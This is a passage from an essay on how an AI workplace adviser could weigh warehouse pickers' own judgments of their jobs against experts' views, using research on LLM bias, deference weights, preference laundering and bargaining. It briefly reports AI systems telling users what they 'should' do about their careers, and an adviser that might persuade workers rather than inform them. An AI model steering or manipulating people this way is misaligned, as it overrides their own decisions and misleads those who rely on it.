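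GPT-4's ratings of job prestige best matched those of white respondents over 25, and non-white men were among the groups whose ratings it matched worst. Instructing it to answer as a non-white man aged 55 or over hardly improved the match with that group's ratings. An AI adviser like this would have reproduced the majority's view of low-status work even when asked for another group's.

The respondents were mostly rating jobs they had never done. If GPT-4 had matched their ratings perfectly, it would have repeated their mistakes, so the match would not have made it a good judge of welfare.

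Later models have shown other effects of occupation and class. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people judged a person in a short scenario. Changing the person's occupation between butcher, firefighter and construction worker made no significant difference to people's judgments, but occupation accounted for roughly 66 percent of the variation in judgments by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two models also differed over which occupation they condemned most, so they had not simply absorbed the same prejudice from the public.

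Bias can also affect how a model talks to workers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, asked three small open models career questions and added a line about the user. The complexity of the answers changed depending on whether the user claimed a high or a low income, while race and gender made little difference. However, race and gender did affect a measure, taken inside the models, of how expert the user seemed. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences in the answers. An operator who tests a model only by reading its answers could miss a bias that appears later, in a different task.

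### Predicting how satisfied people are

Rating occupations is easier than predicting how a particular person feels. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their income, health and education. They asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, then compared the predictions with people's own answers.

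The models' guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A simple statistical formula fitted to other people's answers in the same survey was off by 1.37. The formula had an advantage, since the models had not been fitted to the survey. But an operator who has real answers from pickers could fit a formula too, and it would probably predict more accurately than a model asked to guess.

All four models gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had. Three gave too much weight to education. They also overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction. If the same errors applied to jobs, an adviser would give too much weight to the pickers' lack of degrees and too little to their pay and lack of control. It might also overestimate the harm of replacing them. The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom an adviser on welfare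 most needs to identify.

The researchers suspected that models rely on how similar descriptions sound. They gave the models fabricated research in which one imaginary experience, such as having a dinosaur companion, raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. They then asked about experiences worded to fall between the two. Three of the models' predictions changed gradually with the wording, though the fabricated research had not mentioned these cases. A model trained on many essays about soul-destroying assembly lines might treat picking as soul-destroying too, because the descriptions sound alike.

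### Simulating workers' answers

Ranjit and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can rate tasks in place of workers. They compared GPT-4o's simulated answers with those of people familiar with the tasks before extending their ratings from 171 tasks to 10,131.

On a five-point scale, the model's ratings differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers' ratings differed from one another (about 1.0). Adding the model as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.634 to 0.742.

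Most of that increase did not come from insight into the tasks. When the researchers shuffled the model's ratings across tasks, adding them still raised agreement by 0.079, compared with the original gain of 0.108. The remaining gain of about 0.03 is small, but it is evidence that the model knew something about particular tasks.

The researchers also repeated their main analysis with only the workers' ratings. Six of the seven differences between tasks with high and low exposure to AI held up. The exception was the difference in whether tasks require novel ideas or creativity, so the finding that AI threatens creative tasks depends more on the model's answers than on the workers'.

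In one disagreement, the model treated reviewing, classifying and recording survey data as routine, while a worker emphasized the creativity and moral judgment involved. Outsiders may make the same mistake about picking, but the test could not show how often the model would, because most of the tasks tested were done on computers.

### Right on average, wrong about groups

A model can predict a warehouse's average satisfaction correctly and still be badly wrong about some of the people in it. Suppose 80 day-shift pickers rate their jobs 7 out of 10 and 20 night-shift pickers rate theirs 2:

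(80 × 7 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 6.0

A model that predicts 6 for everyone gets the average exactly right, but it is off by one point for each day-shift picker and four points for each night-shift picker. If the operator plans to automate only the night shift, its predictions will make it seem that the robots would replace fairly contented people.

Research reviewed in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) found that simulated survey answers can come close to survey averages while varying less than people's answers do. The simulated links between people's characteristics and their answers also often differed from those in the real survey, and were sometimes reversed. For example, a model might predict that older blue-collar workers are less satisfied than younger ones, when Pew found that they are more satisfied.

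Some tests of accuracy cannot detect such errors. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a labor agency that has records of employees' ages, education and job levels but no survey of their satisfaction, and wants a model to predict it. For numerical answers, the researchers compared only the overall spread of predicted and real answers, so a model could score perfectly even if it swapped every satisfied worker's answer with a dissatisfied worker's. For multiple-choice questions, they checked individual answers, and the older GPT and Llama models they used were right less than half the time. They recommend such simulations for exploration, not as a replacement for surveys.

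The choice of model also affects the results. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used nine models to rate 1,100 combinations of tasks and occupations, then used the ratings to study online job vacancies. After controlling for whether jobs can be done from home, seven models' ratings gave a significant positive relationship and two gave a small negative one. An operator who consulted only one model would not have seen this disagreement.

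Newer models would probably do better on many of these tests, but they would still need the right information. Occupation explained only 7 percent of the variation in job satisfaction in the Estonian study, so even an excellent model cannot tell from the job title "picker" whether someone likes the job. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) proposes giving a model about 175 of each person's real survey answers instead of only facts such as age and sex. An operator who can collect that many answers could instead ask the pickers whether they like their jobs.

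A model may be more useful for estimating how answers vary within a group than for impersonating its members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models are better at estimating this variation, and that their impersonations can turn groups into caricatures. The operator could have the adviser estimate what share of each shift would rate the job below 4, then check the estimates by surveying some pickers from every shift. If the estimates for the night shift are wrong, the operator should survey the rest of that shift before relying on the adviser.

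## How an AI adviser could weigh the two judgments

The pickers think they would be better off keeping their jobs, but the experts think the pickers would be better off without them. Even with good data on both sides, the adviser needs a rule for combining the two judgments. The simplest is a weighted average.

### The deference weight

Suppose the pickers and the experts have both rated how well off the pickers would be under each option, on a scale from 0 to 10. The *deference weight*, or w, is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the workers' own judgment counts against the outside judgment. The value of an option to the workers is then:

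w × workers' rating + (1 − w) × outside rating

If w is 1, only the pickers' rating counts. If w is 0, only the experts' rating does.

On average, the pickers rate keeping the job 1.5 points higher than automating it. The experts rate automating it 1 point higher. Keeping the job therefore wins if:

1.5w > 1 × (1 − w)

Adding w to both sides gives 2.5w > 1, so keeping the job wins if w is above 0.4. The same steps work for any pair of gaps and give the break-even weight:

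break-even w = outside gap / (outside gap + worker gap)

The adviser can often make a recommendation without an exact weight. Someone who thinks w should be 0.5 and someone who thinks it should be 0.9 would both keep the pickers' jobs. They would need to settle their disagreement only if the break-even weight fell between 0.5 and 0.9.

The calculation assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If the experts rate cautiously, so that one of their points means as much as two of the pickers', the outside gap is 2 on the pickers' scale and the break-even weight is 2/3.5, or about 0.57. The operator could check the assumption by having both groups rate the same descriptions of imaginary jobs.

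### Two meanings of the weight

The weight could describe how accurate each group is. There would then be a fact about how much better or worse off the pickers would be, and both ratings would be imperfect estimates of it. If the errors are independent and neither group is biased, the most accurate combination gives each estimate a weight that depends on its error variance, which is the square of its typical error:

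w = outside error variance / (outside error variance + worker error variance)

Suppose the experts' estimate is typically off by 1.5 points, so its variance is 2.25. Each picker's estimate is typically off by 2 points, but the adviser averages the estimates of 100 pickers, so their random errors mostly cancel out. The variance of that average is 2²/100, or 0.04. The formula then gives a w of 0.98, so the experts' estimate barely affects the result.

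That figure is too high if the pickers share some errors. They may all fear the same supervisor, and none of them can tell from experience what picking does to knees over ten years. If the shared error is typically 1 point, the variance of their average is 1.04 and w falls to 0.68. Surveying 10,000 pickers would raise w only to 0.69. The adviser therefore has to estimate the shared error separately, for example by comparing anonymous answers with signed ones.

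Experts can share errors too. Participants in the German experiment on paternalism steered other people toward what they wanted for themselves. If experts do the same, ten experts who would all hate repetitive work don't provide ten independent judgments of it.

When w is 0.68, keeping the job comes out about 0.7 points ahead of automation. The typical error of this combined estimate is about 0.8 points, so if the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that automation would be better for the pickers. This doubt gives the operator a reason to start with a reversible step, such as automating a single aisle.

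If the adviser knows the direction of an error, it should correct the rating instead of giving it less weight. For example, if the pickers favor keeping the job by only 1 point when they answer anonymously, the worker gap is 1 and the break-even weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

The two groups may agree on the facts but disagree about what makes a job good. The experts may hold that a good job challenges people, while the pickers hold that it ends on time and leaves the mind free. More data would then make each rating more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together. In this case, the weight expresses how much authority each ideal should have over the pickers' lives. No survey can establish that, and choosing any weight, including 0.5, is a moral decision.

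Most real disagreements probably mix facts and ideals. The adviser could partly separate them by showing both groups the same evidence on injuries, pay and other jobs, then asking for new ratings. Any part of the gap between their ratings that disappears was about facts. The adviser should report that the formula for accuracy doesn't apply to the rest.

### Pickers who disagree with one another

The worker gap of 1.5 is an average, and very different groups of pickers could produce it. Suppose 70 out of 100 pickers rate keeping the job 3 points higher, while the other 30 rate automation 2 points higher because they would like to leave with severance pay:

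(70 × 3 − 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.5

In another warehouse, 40 pickers rate keeping the job 4.5 points higher than automation, and 60 rate automation half a point higher than keeping the job. The average is again 1.5 points in favor of keeping the job, but most of the pickers would vote for automation. An adviser that counted votes would recommend automation in the second warehouse, while an adviser that averaged ratings would recommend against it in both.

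The operator should specify which method to use, because the way developers train language models resembles voting. Developers commonly collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind of answer people chose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling choices this way is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule based on how each person ranks the options. Rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels. A model trained this way won't necessarily count survey answers the same way, but the operator shouldn't assume it will average them.

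The best-known argument for averaging is based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the theorem assumes that everyone involved satisfies certain axioms of rational choice, and that the decision-maker prefers one option to another whenever everybody else does. The decision-maker must then rank the options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each the same probability.

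The theorem supports adding up different people's welfare, so it could justify averaging across the pickers. It does not justify averaging a picker's rating with an expert's opinion of that picker, because the expert's opinion isn't another person's welfare. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what will happen, but pickers are likely to differ about their chances of finding other work.

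### What the pickers would earn afterward

Both ratings depend on how likely the pickers are to find similarly paid work. Suppose the pickers would favor keeping the job by 0.5 points if they were certain to find such work, but by 3.5 points if they were certain not to. The experts would favor automation by 2 points in the first case and keeping the job by 1 point in the second. The original gaps of 1.5 and 1 correspond to a two-thirds chance of finding similarly paid work. The table shows the effect of changing that chance.

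| Chance of similarly paid work | Pickers favor keeping the job by | Experts favor automation by | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.68 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At a 33 percent chance, the experts see no advantage in automation, so keeping the job is the better choice at any w above zero. At 90 percent, even a w of 0.68 only produces a tie. Better forecasts of the pickers' incomes could therefore settle the question sooner than arguing about whose judgment deserves more weight. Kitchen jobs, a common alternative for warehouse workers, usually pay less, which is a reason to doubt the more optimistic forecasts.

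The adviser should also ask the experts whether they considered income. If they rated only the tasks, their 1-point gap measures something different from the pickers' and doesn't belong in the same formula.

The operator can change the pickers' prospects as well as predict them. If it guaranteed similarly paid work elsewhere in the company, the pickers would favor keeping the job by only 0.5 points, which would mean their reluctance to give it up had been mostly about money. The break-even weight would then be 0.8.

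### Changing which preferences count

Full deference means setting w at 1 and accepting the pickers' preferences as they are. In the warehouse with 70 contented pickers, the adviser would recommend keeping the jobs. It would need no theory of what makes a job good, but a preference based on a false belief about injuries would count as much as one based on an accurate belief. The 30 who want to leave would also have to stay or resign without severance pay.

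Harsanyi wanted to count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Suppose the pickers see the injury records and a description of the new technician jobs, and 20 of the 70 contented pickers switch sides. The average still favors keeping the jobs, but only by 0.5 points, and a vote would be tied.

The adviser should show the pickers the records and ask them, rather than predict this result. A prediction would reintroduce outside judgment, since it would depend on the adviser's view of what a sensible person would want. Language models also make errors when predicting life satisfaction.

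Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a "partial solution." Relying on them works when people's preferences change because they learn something. But a picker who has come to enjoy the work after years with few alternatives hasn't necessarily learned or overlooked any fact, so information can't establish whether his old or new preference should count.

Another approach leaves some preferences out. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in the 1980s for "laundering" people's preferences in this way before counting them in public decisions. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, lists three problems that could call for laundering: people have preferences for things that harm them, preferences about how others behave, and preferences that adapt to their circumstances.

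In the warehouse, the second problem has the clearest solution. If some day-shift pickers want robots on the night shift because they dislike the people who work it, the adviser can leave that preference out, since it isn't about the day-shift pickers' own jobs.

Filtering out adaptive preferences is riskier. Suppose the experts decide that 51 of the 70 contented pickers like the job only because the town has no other employer. Without those 51, the average narrowly favors automation. The experts have then determined the result by excluding people who disagree with them, in effect setting w at zero for half the workforce. A filter is easier to defend if, before seeing the answers, the operator commits to a narrow test, such as whether the preference is consistent with adequate food and health.

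### Correcting means but not ends

A weak paternalist would accept the experts' help with facts and ignore their ideals. To apply this to the warehouse, the adviser would need to know why the experts favor automation. Suppose 0.4 points of their 1-point gap come from the risk of injury and 0.6 from boredom. The adviser would show the pickers the evidence on injuries and leave out the 0.6 points, which reflect the experts' ideals. It should also leave out the 0.4 points, because the informed pickers' new ratings already account for injuries and including the points would count injuries twice.

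The adviser also needs to know the pickers' ends. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a paper on how to elicit those ends, distinguishes preferences from values. In its account, preferences depend on how people currently understand their options, while values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. A picker might prefer the day shift because she values having dinner with her children. If she learned that the technician job would also get her home by six, she might change her preference without changing her values.

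The line between means and ends is not always clear. A picker who says he wants "a quiet life" might mean little conversation, no promotion or no debt. The adviser could interpret the phrase to support a particular recommendation, so it should check its interpretation with him. If the experts object to the quiet life itself, this approach gives their objection no weight.

### A floor for health and safety

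Some conditions may be unacceptable however highly the pickers rate the job. Before the adviser compares ratings, a floor excludes any option that fails a minimum standard, such as a limit on the rate of serious injury. The floor applies even when w is 1.

If picking fails the standard at the current pace but passes at a slower one, the floor excludes only the job as it is now. The pickers and the experts would then have to rate slower picking, which neither group has yet considered. If slower picking also failed, as it might under a strict standard, the operator would have to change the lifting itself or automate it. People who work alongside the robots would need the same protection, because some robotic warehouses have higher injury rates.

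The floor is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect a picker from risks he knows and accepts. But it can also serve the pickers' own wishes. Each may want a slower pace but fear losing shifts if he slows down alone, so they might all vote for a limit that none of them could get individually. By contrast, limiting repetitive work to prevent boredom doesn't benefit someone who enjoys such work.

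### Adding options instead of choosing for people

The operator could offer severance pay or transfers to the pickers who want to leave and replace only them with robots, instead of treating all 100 alike.

In the warehouse with 70 contented pickers, keeping everyone changes nothing, so it scores zero. Full automation costs the pickers 150 points in total by their own ratings, but benefits them by 100 points according to the experts. Under the voluntary plan, the 30 who leave gain 2 points each by their own ratings and 1 point each according to the experts, for totals of 60 and 30. The voluntary plan therefore beats keeping everyone at any weight. It beats full automation if:

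60w + 30(1 − w) > −150w + 100(1 − w)

This simplifies to w > 0.25. People who put w at 0.3 would have automated all the jobs under the two original options, but they should prefer the voluntary plan. Adding an option has made the weight matter less.

The calculation leaves out some of the plan's drawbacks. A half-automated warehouse may be more expensive to run than a fully manual or fully automated one. The pickers who stay may lose friends on their shift or end up feeding the machines. A supervisor can also make almost any departure look voluntary by making life unpleasant for those who stay. The operator should let the pickers see the new job before they choose and allow those who leave to come back within a few months.

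### What AI systems should aim at

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, face a more general version of this problem. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

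In the warehouse, these targets lead to different advice. The operator's instruction is to consider welfare and cost. The operator may intend to save money without a scandal, and its past choices may reveal a preference for whatever is cheapest. Its values might include treating long-serving staff decently, even if nobody mentioned this in the request.

All of these belong to the operator. The pickers are not the adviser's users, so a system could match its user's wishes perfectly and still ignore the pickers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the preferences, goals and well-being of people other than the user. They clearly need to for workplace advice, because the people whose welfare is at stake are usually not the ones asking for it.

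Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. In their view, a good assistant is aware of its ignorance about what people want. When options are hard to compare, it helps people make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It also respects the values of people other than its user.

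Under this approach, a workplace adviser's role might require it to report the pickers' views accurately, separate facts from ideals, and avoid presenting a chosen weight as a finding. The pickers and the operator could agree on these standards even if they disagreed about the robots. But the approach solves only part of the problem and moves the rest to the negotiation of the standards, where people would have unequal power.

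Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. They offer two possible reasons, which match the two meanings of w. Those people may have a stronger moral claim, and they tend to know more about the effects. The argument is about judging which AI outputs are harmful, but it fits jobs well. Workers' knowledge supports a high w for how the work feels but not for its long-term effects on their knees, while the moral reason applies to both.

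*Constructive Alignment* raises a more recent objection, that a developer who judges a system only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences cannot distinguish one that respects their choices from one that shapes what they come to want. If the adviser interviews the pickers about the robots and the worker gap falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the pickers may have learned something, or the adviser may have persuaded them to change their minds.

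The operator could test this by having a union representative or an independent nurse present the same facts to a randomly chosen half of the pickers. If those pickers still favor keeping the job by 1.5 points, the adviser's presentation, not the facts, probably caused the change. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

### Rules that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, which bears on how a system built on them would advise the operator. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aims to maximize users' autonomy and avoid paternalism. A model may politely push back if a request seems to run against the user's interests, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions." If a user asks whether to end a relationship, the model should help them think it through instead of answering for them.

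OpenAI has since revised the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and none concerns users' autonomy.

The operator is the user here, so these rules mainly protect the operator from paternalism. If a picker asks the same model whether to accept severance pay, the model should respect the picker's decision. But when the operator asks whether to replace that picker, the picker is a third party. OpenAI instructs its models to consider third parties' likely goals and preferences when interpreting a request, but does not give them the authority to direct the model.

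A company that builds a product on the model has more authority over the model than the product's users do. It could set w at 0.2 in hidden instructions, and the operator might never know. By default, the model should not mislead users or third parties, including by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. But a developer can explicitly override some defaults of this kind, subject to OpenAI's other policies. The pickers would therefore be safer if the operator had to disclose the adviser's instructions.

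OpenAI also has its models assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization and human flourishing. This assumption could lead an adviser to favor demanding work over an easy job that leaves time for other things. The assumption cannot override instructions, and one clear statement from a picker should outweigh it. But an adviser that never speaks to the pickers wouldn't hear such a statement.

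OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The argument also applies to theories of good work. A model that refused to help automate jobs its developer considered meaningful would impose the developer's theory on every warehouse that used it. Yet obeying the customer isn't neutral either, because customers who buy workplace advice are mostly employers.

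*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants leave important decisions to their users. An assistant loses 8 points for making the decision or pushing strongly for one choice, 4 for steering the user subtly, and 2 for failing to mention that the decision is up to the user. This standard is sensible when a picker asks about her own career. It suits the operator less well, because a firm may reasonably pay for a definite recommendation, and leaving the decision to the operator does not help the pickers.

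Models don't always meet the standard even with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an AI system told people what they "should" do about their career paths and other matters without referring them back to their own values. Many of these people had asked for its approval and later adopted its judgments as their own. These cases don't show how common the problem is. But a picker who consults a chatbot before answering the survey may be reporting the chatbot's opinion of picking, and the adviser would then count an outside judgment as a worker's.

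### When the employer pays for the advice

An operator that wants robots can get the adviser to recommend automation without openly ignoring the pickers. It can set w at 0.35, just below the break-even weight, so that the report appears to give their views serious weight. It can get the same recommendation by choosing different experts or by assuming a 90 percent chance of similarly paid work.

The adviser could report the break-even weight instead of choosing a weight itself. It would tell everyone involved that keeping the jobs is better for the pickers if their judgment deserves more than 40 percent of the weight, and it would list the income assumptions behind that figure. The operator could still choose automation, but it would have to argue that the pickers' judgment deserves no more than 40 percent or admit that it had other reasons.

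The operator's other reasons may be strong. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that firms have incentives to automate even when another technology would be more productive. One incentive is to avoid paying *rents*, which are wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse produces $100 of value, of which $30 goes to the pickers and $70 to the owners. If automation reduces the total to $90 but the owners receive $80 of it, they gain $10 even though the warehouse produces less.

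Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks with high rents, meaning pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere, and that this reduces workers' earnings. Many pickers may receive some rent, since most of the Amazon workers in the Illinois survey earned more than in their previous job. A picker may like the job partly because of that rent, which the operator has a reason to remove.

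Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to depend less on its members. The American tax code taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to replace them. An adviser that compares the operator's after-tax costs could therefore recommend robots that use more of society's resources than the pickers do.

AI companies face related incentives. If employers prefer automation, developers profit from supplying it, and start-ups build what they can sell to the dominant firms. Acemoglu and colleagues add that many AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal, which directs effort away from tools that make workers more valuable. A company that sells both warehouse robots and advice about them would have an especially obvious conflict of interest.

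The same technology can be used to help workers or to control them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant for cleaners that a start-up developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts for each cleaner, shows videos on how to remove stubborn stains, and uses a camera to check that the job is finished. Amazon's app for its Flex delivery drivers, which hires, monitors and dismisses them, is probably not very different technically. The researchers cannot predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant to control workers.

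A system that surveys the pickers raises the same concern. The operator could use their stated preferences to improve their shifts, or to work out how little severance pay they would accept. Engineers could also automate the pickers' tasks using detailed accounts of them. The pickers have good reason to ask who will see their answers before answering honestly.

Acemoglu and colleagues would measure progress by whether a technology makes workers' skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technologies into five kinds and find that only the kind that creates new tasks requiring new expertise is unambiguously good for workers. Training pickers to repair the robots would be an example. Gans replies in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he does not know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that their paper makes it clear.

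The definition leaves out much of what matters to the pickers. Acemoglu and colleagues say they mean the market value of expertise, not its ethical or intrinsic value. A technology could raise a picker's wage while making her day lonelier, or lower the market value of her skills while reducing the strain on her back. The adviser could use Acemoglu and colleagues' account to find out why the operator wants robots, but it would still need the pickers' ratings to judge the effect on their welfare.

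### Bargaining, works councils and consultation

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people need to agree collectively on the principles AI systems follow, so that some people don't simply impose their views on others. Workers and employers can already reach such agreements through bargaining and consultation. Acemoglu and colleagues think workers lack a meaningful voice in how firms develop and use AI, and want institutions that would give them one. They suggest that unions press for legal protections, including limits on intrusive monitoring and on untested AI that could endanger workers.

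With bargaining, the two sides don't need to agree on a weight. Suppose robots save the operator $20,000 for each picker they replace, and one picker would leave for $8,000. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off by their own standards. A picker who would leave only for $30,000 keeps the job. Unlike a vote, the payments also show how strongly people feel.

But a picker who is behind on the rent may accept $3,000 to leave a job she loves. Her price is low because she is poor, not because the job matters little to her. A union can help by negotiating a minimum payment for everyone, backed by the threat of a strike.

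Union leaders representing the 70 pickers who want to stay may reject severance pay that the other 30 would welcome. The union could reasonably negotiate the terms and let each picker decide whether to accept them. It could also choose some of the experts and see the adviser's instructions and assumptions, so that the operator doesn't control every input.

In Germany, employers have to consult the works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, about major changes to the business. The council generally cannot stop a change, but it can often compel the employer to agree on compensation for people who lose their jobs. This arrangement matches the distinction between the pickers' welfare and their right to decide, because the operator keeps control of the warehouse but cannot ignore the pickers' losses from the robots. Most private-sector workers in the United States have neither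 a union nor a works council.

Consulting workers may achieve little if their answers can't affect the decision. In the MIT experiment, a promise to use workers' feedback did not improve their expectations of a new technology, although the employer was imaginary. An operator that asks for the pickers' views after ordering the robots is unlikely to get candid answers. The operator should survey them while it can still change its plan, and state in advance which results would lead it to do so.

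Laukkonen and colleagues ask what procedures people should use to settle judgments about flourishing, and what standards they should use to measure success. They think neither question has a purely technical answer. One workable standard for the warehouse is to ask the pickers again a year later, including those who left, and publish the result alongside the adviser's original forecast.

### Customers and future workers

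Customers also have an interest in the decision, because robots might make deliveries cheaper or faster, and the savings could matter a good deal to customers who are themselves poor. But a cheaper parcel doesn't make picking worse for the picker. If an expert rates automation 1 point higher partly because customers would benefit, the adviser will count that benefit as part of the pickers' welfare. The deference weight would then scale the customers' claim by how much anyone trusts the pickers' judgment, which is irrelevant to that claim.

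The pickers' ratings can contain the same confusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall. A picker who favors robots because they would help housebound customers is expressing the second kind. Both groups should therefore rate only how well off the pickers would be, and the adviser should separately report the effects on customers and on the operator's costs. Whoever decides can then judge whether savings for thousands of customers justify a loss to 100 pickers.

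Future workers have claims, but nobody can survey them directly. If the operator keeps all its current pickers but buys robots instead of hiring new pickers, people who would have applied lose an opportunity. Some would have hated picking and left within months, while others would have found it the best job they ever had. Recent recruits and people in nearby kitchen jobs are probably the best available guides to how many would fall into each group.

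Automation may also create jobs for people who would never have applied to be pickers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that there were no car mechanics or aircraft crews until inventions created a need for them. The adviser should count the technician jobs that the operator has budgeted for and treat any others as speculative. It should also record who is likely to get the new jobs, since a job for a newly hired engineer does not compensate a picker who lost hers.
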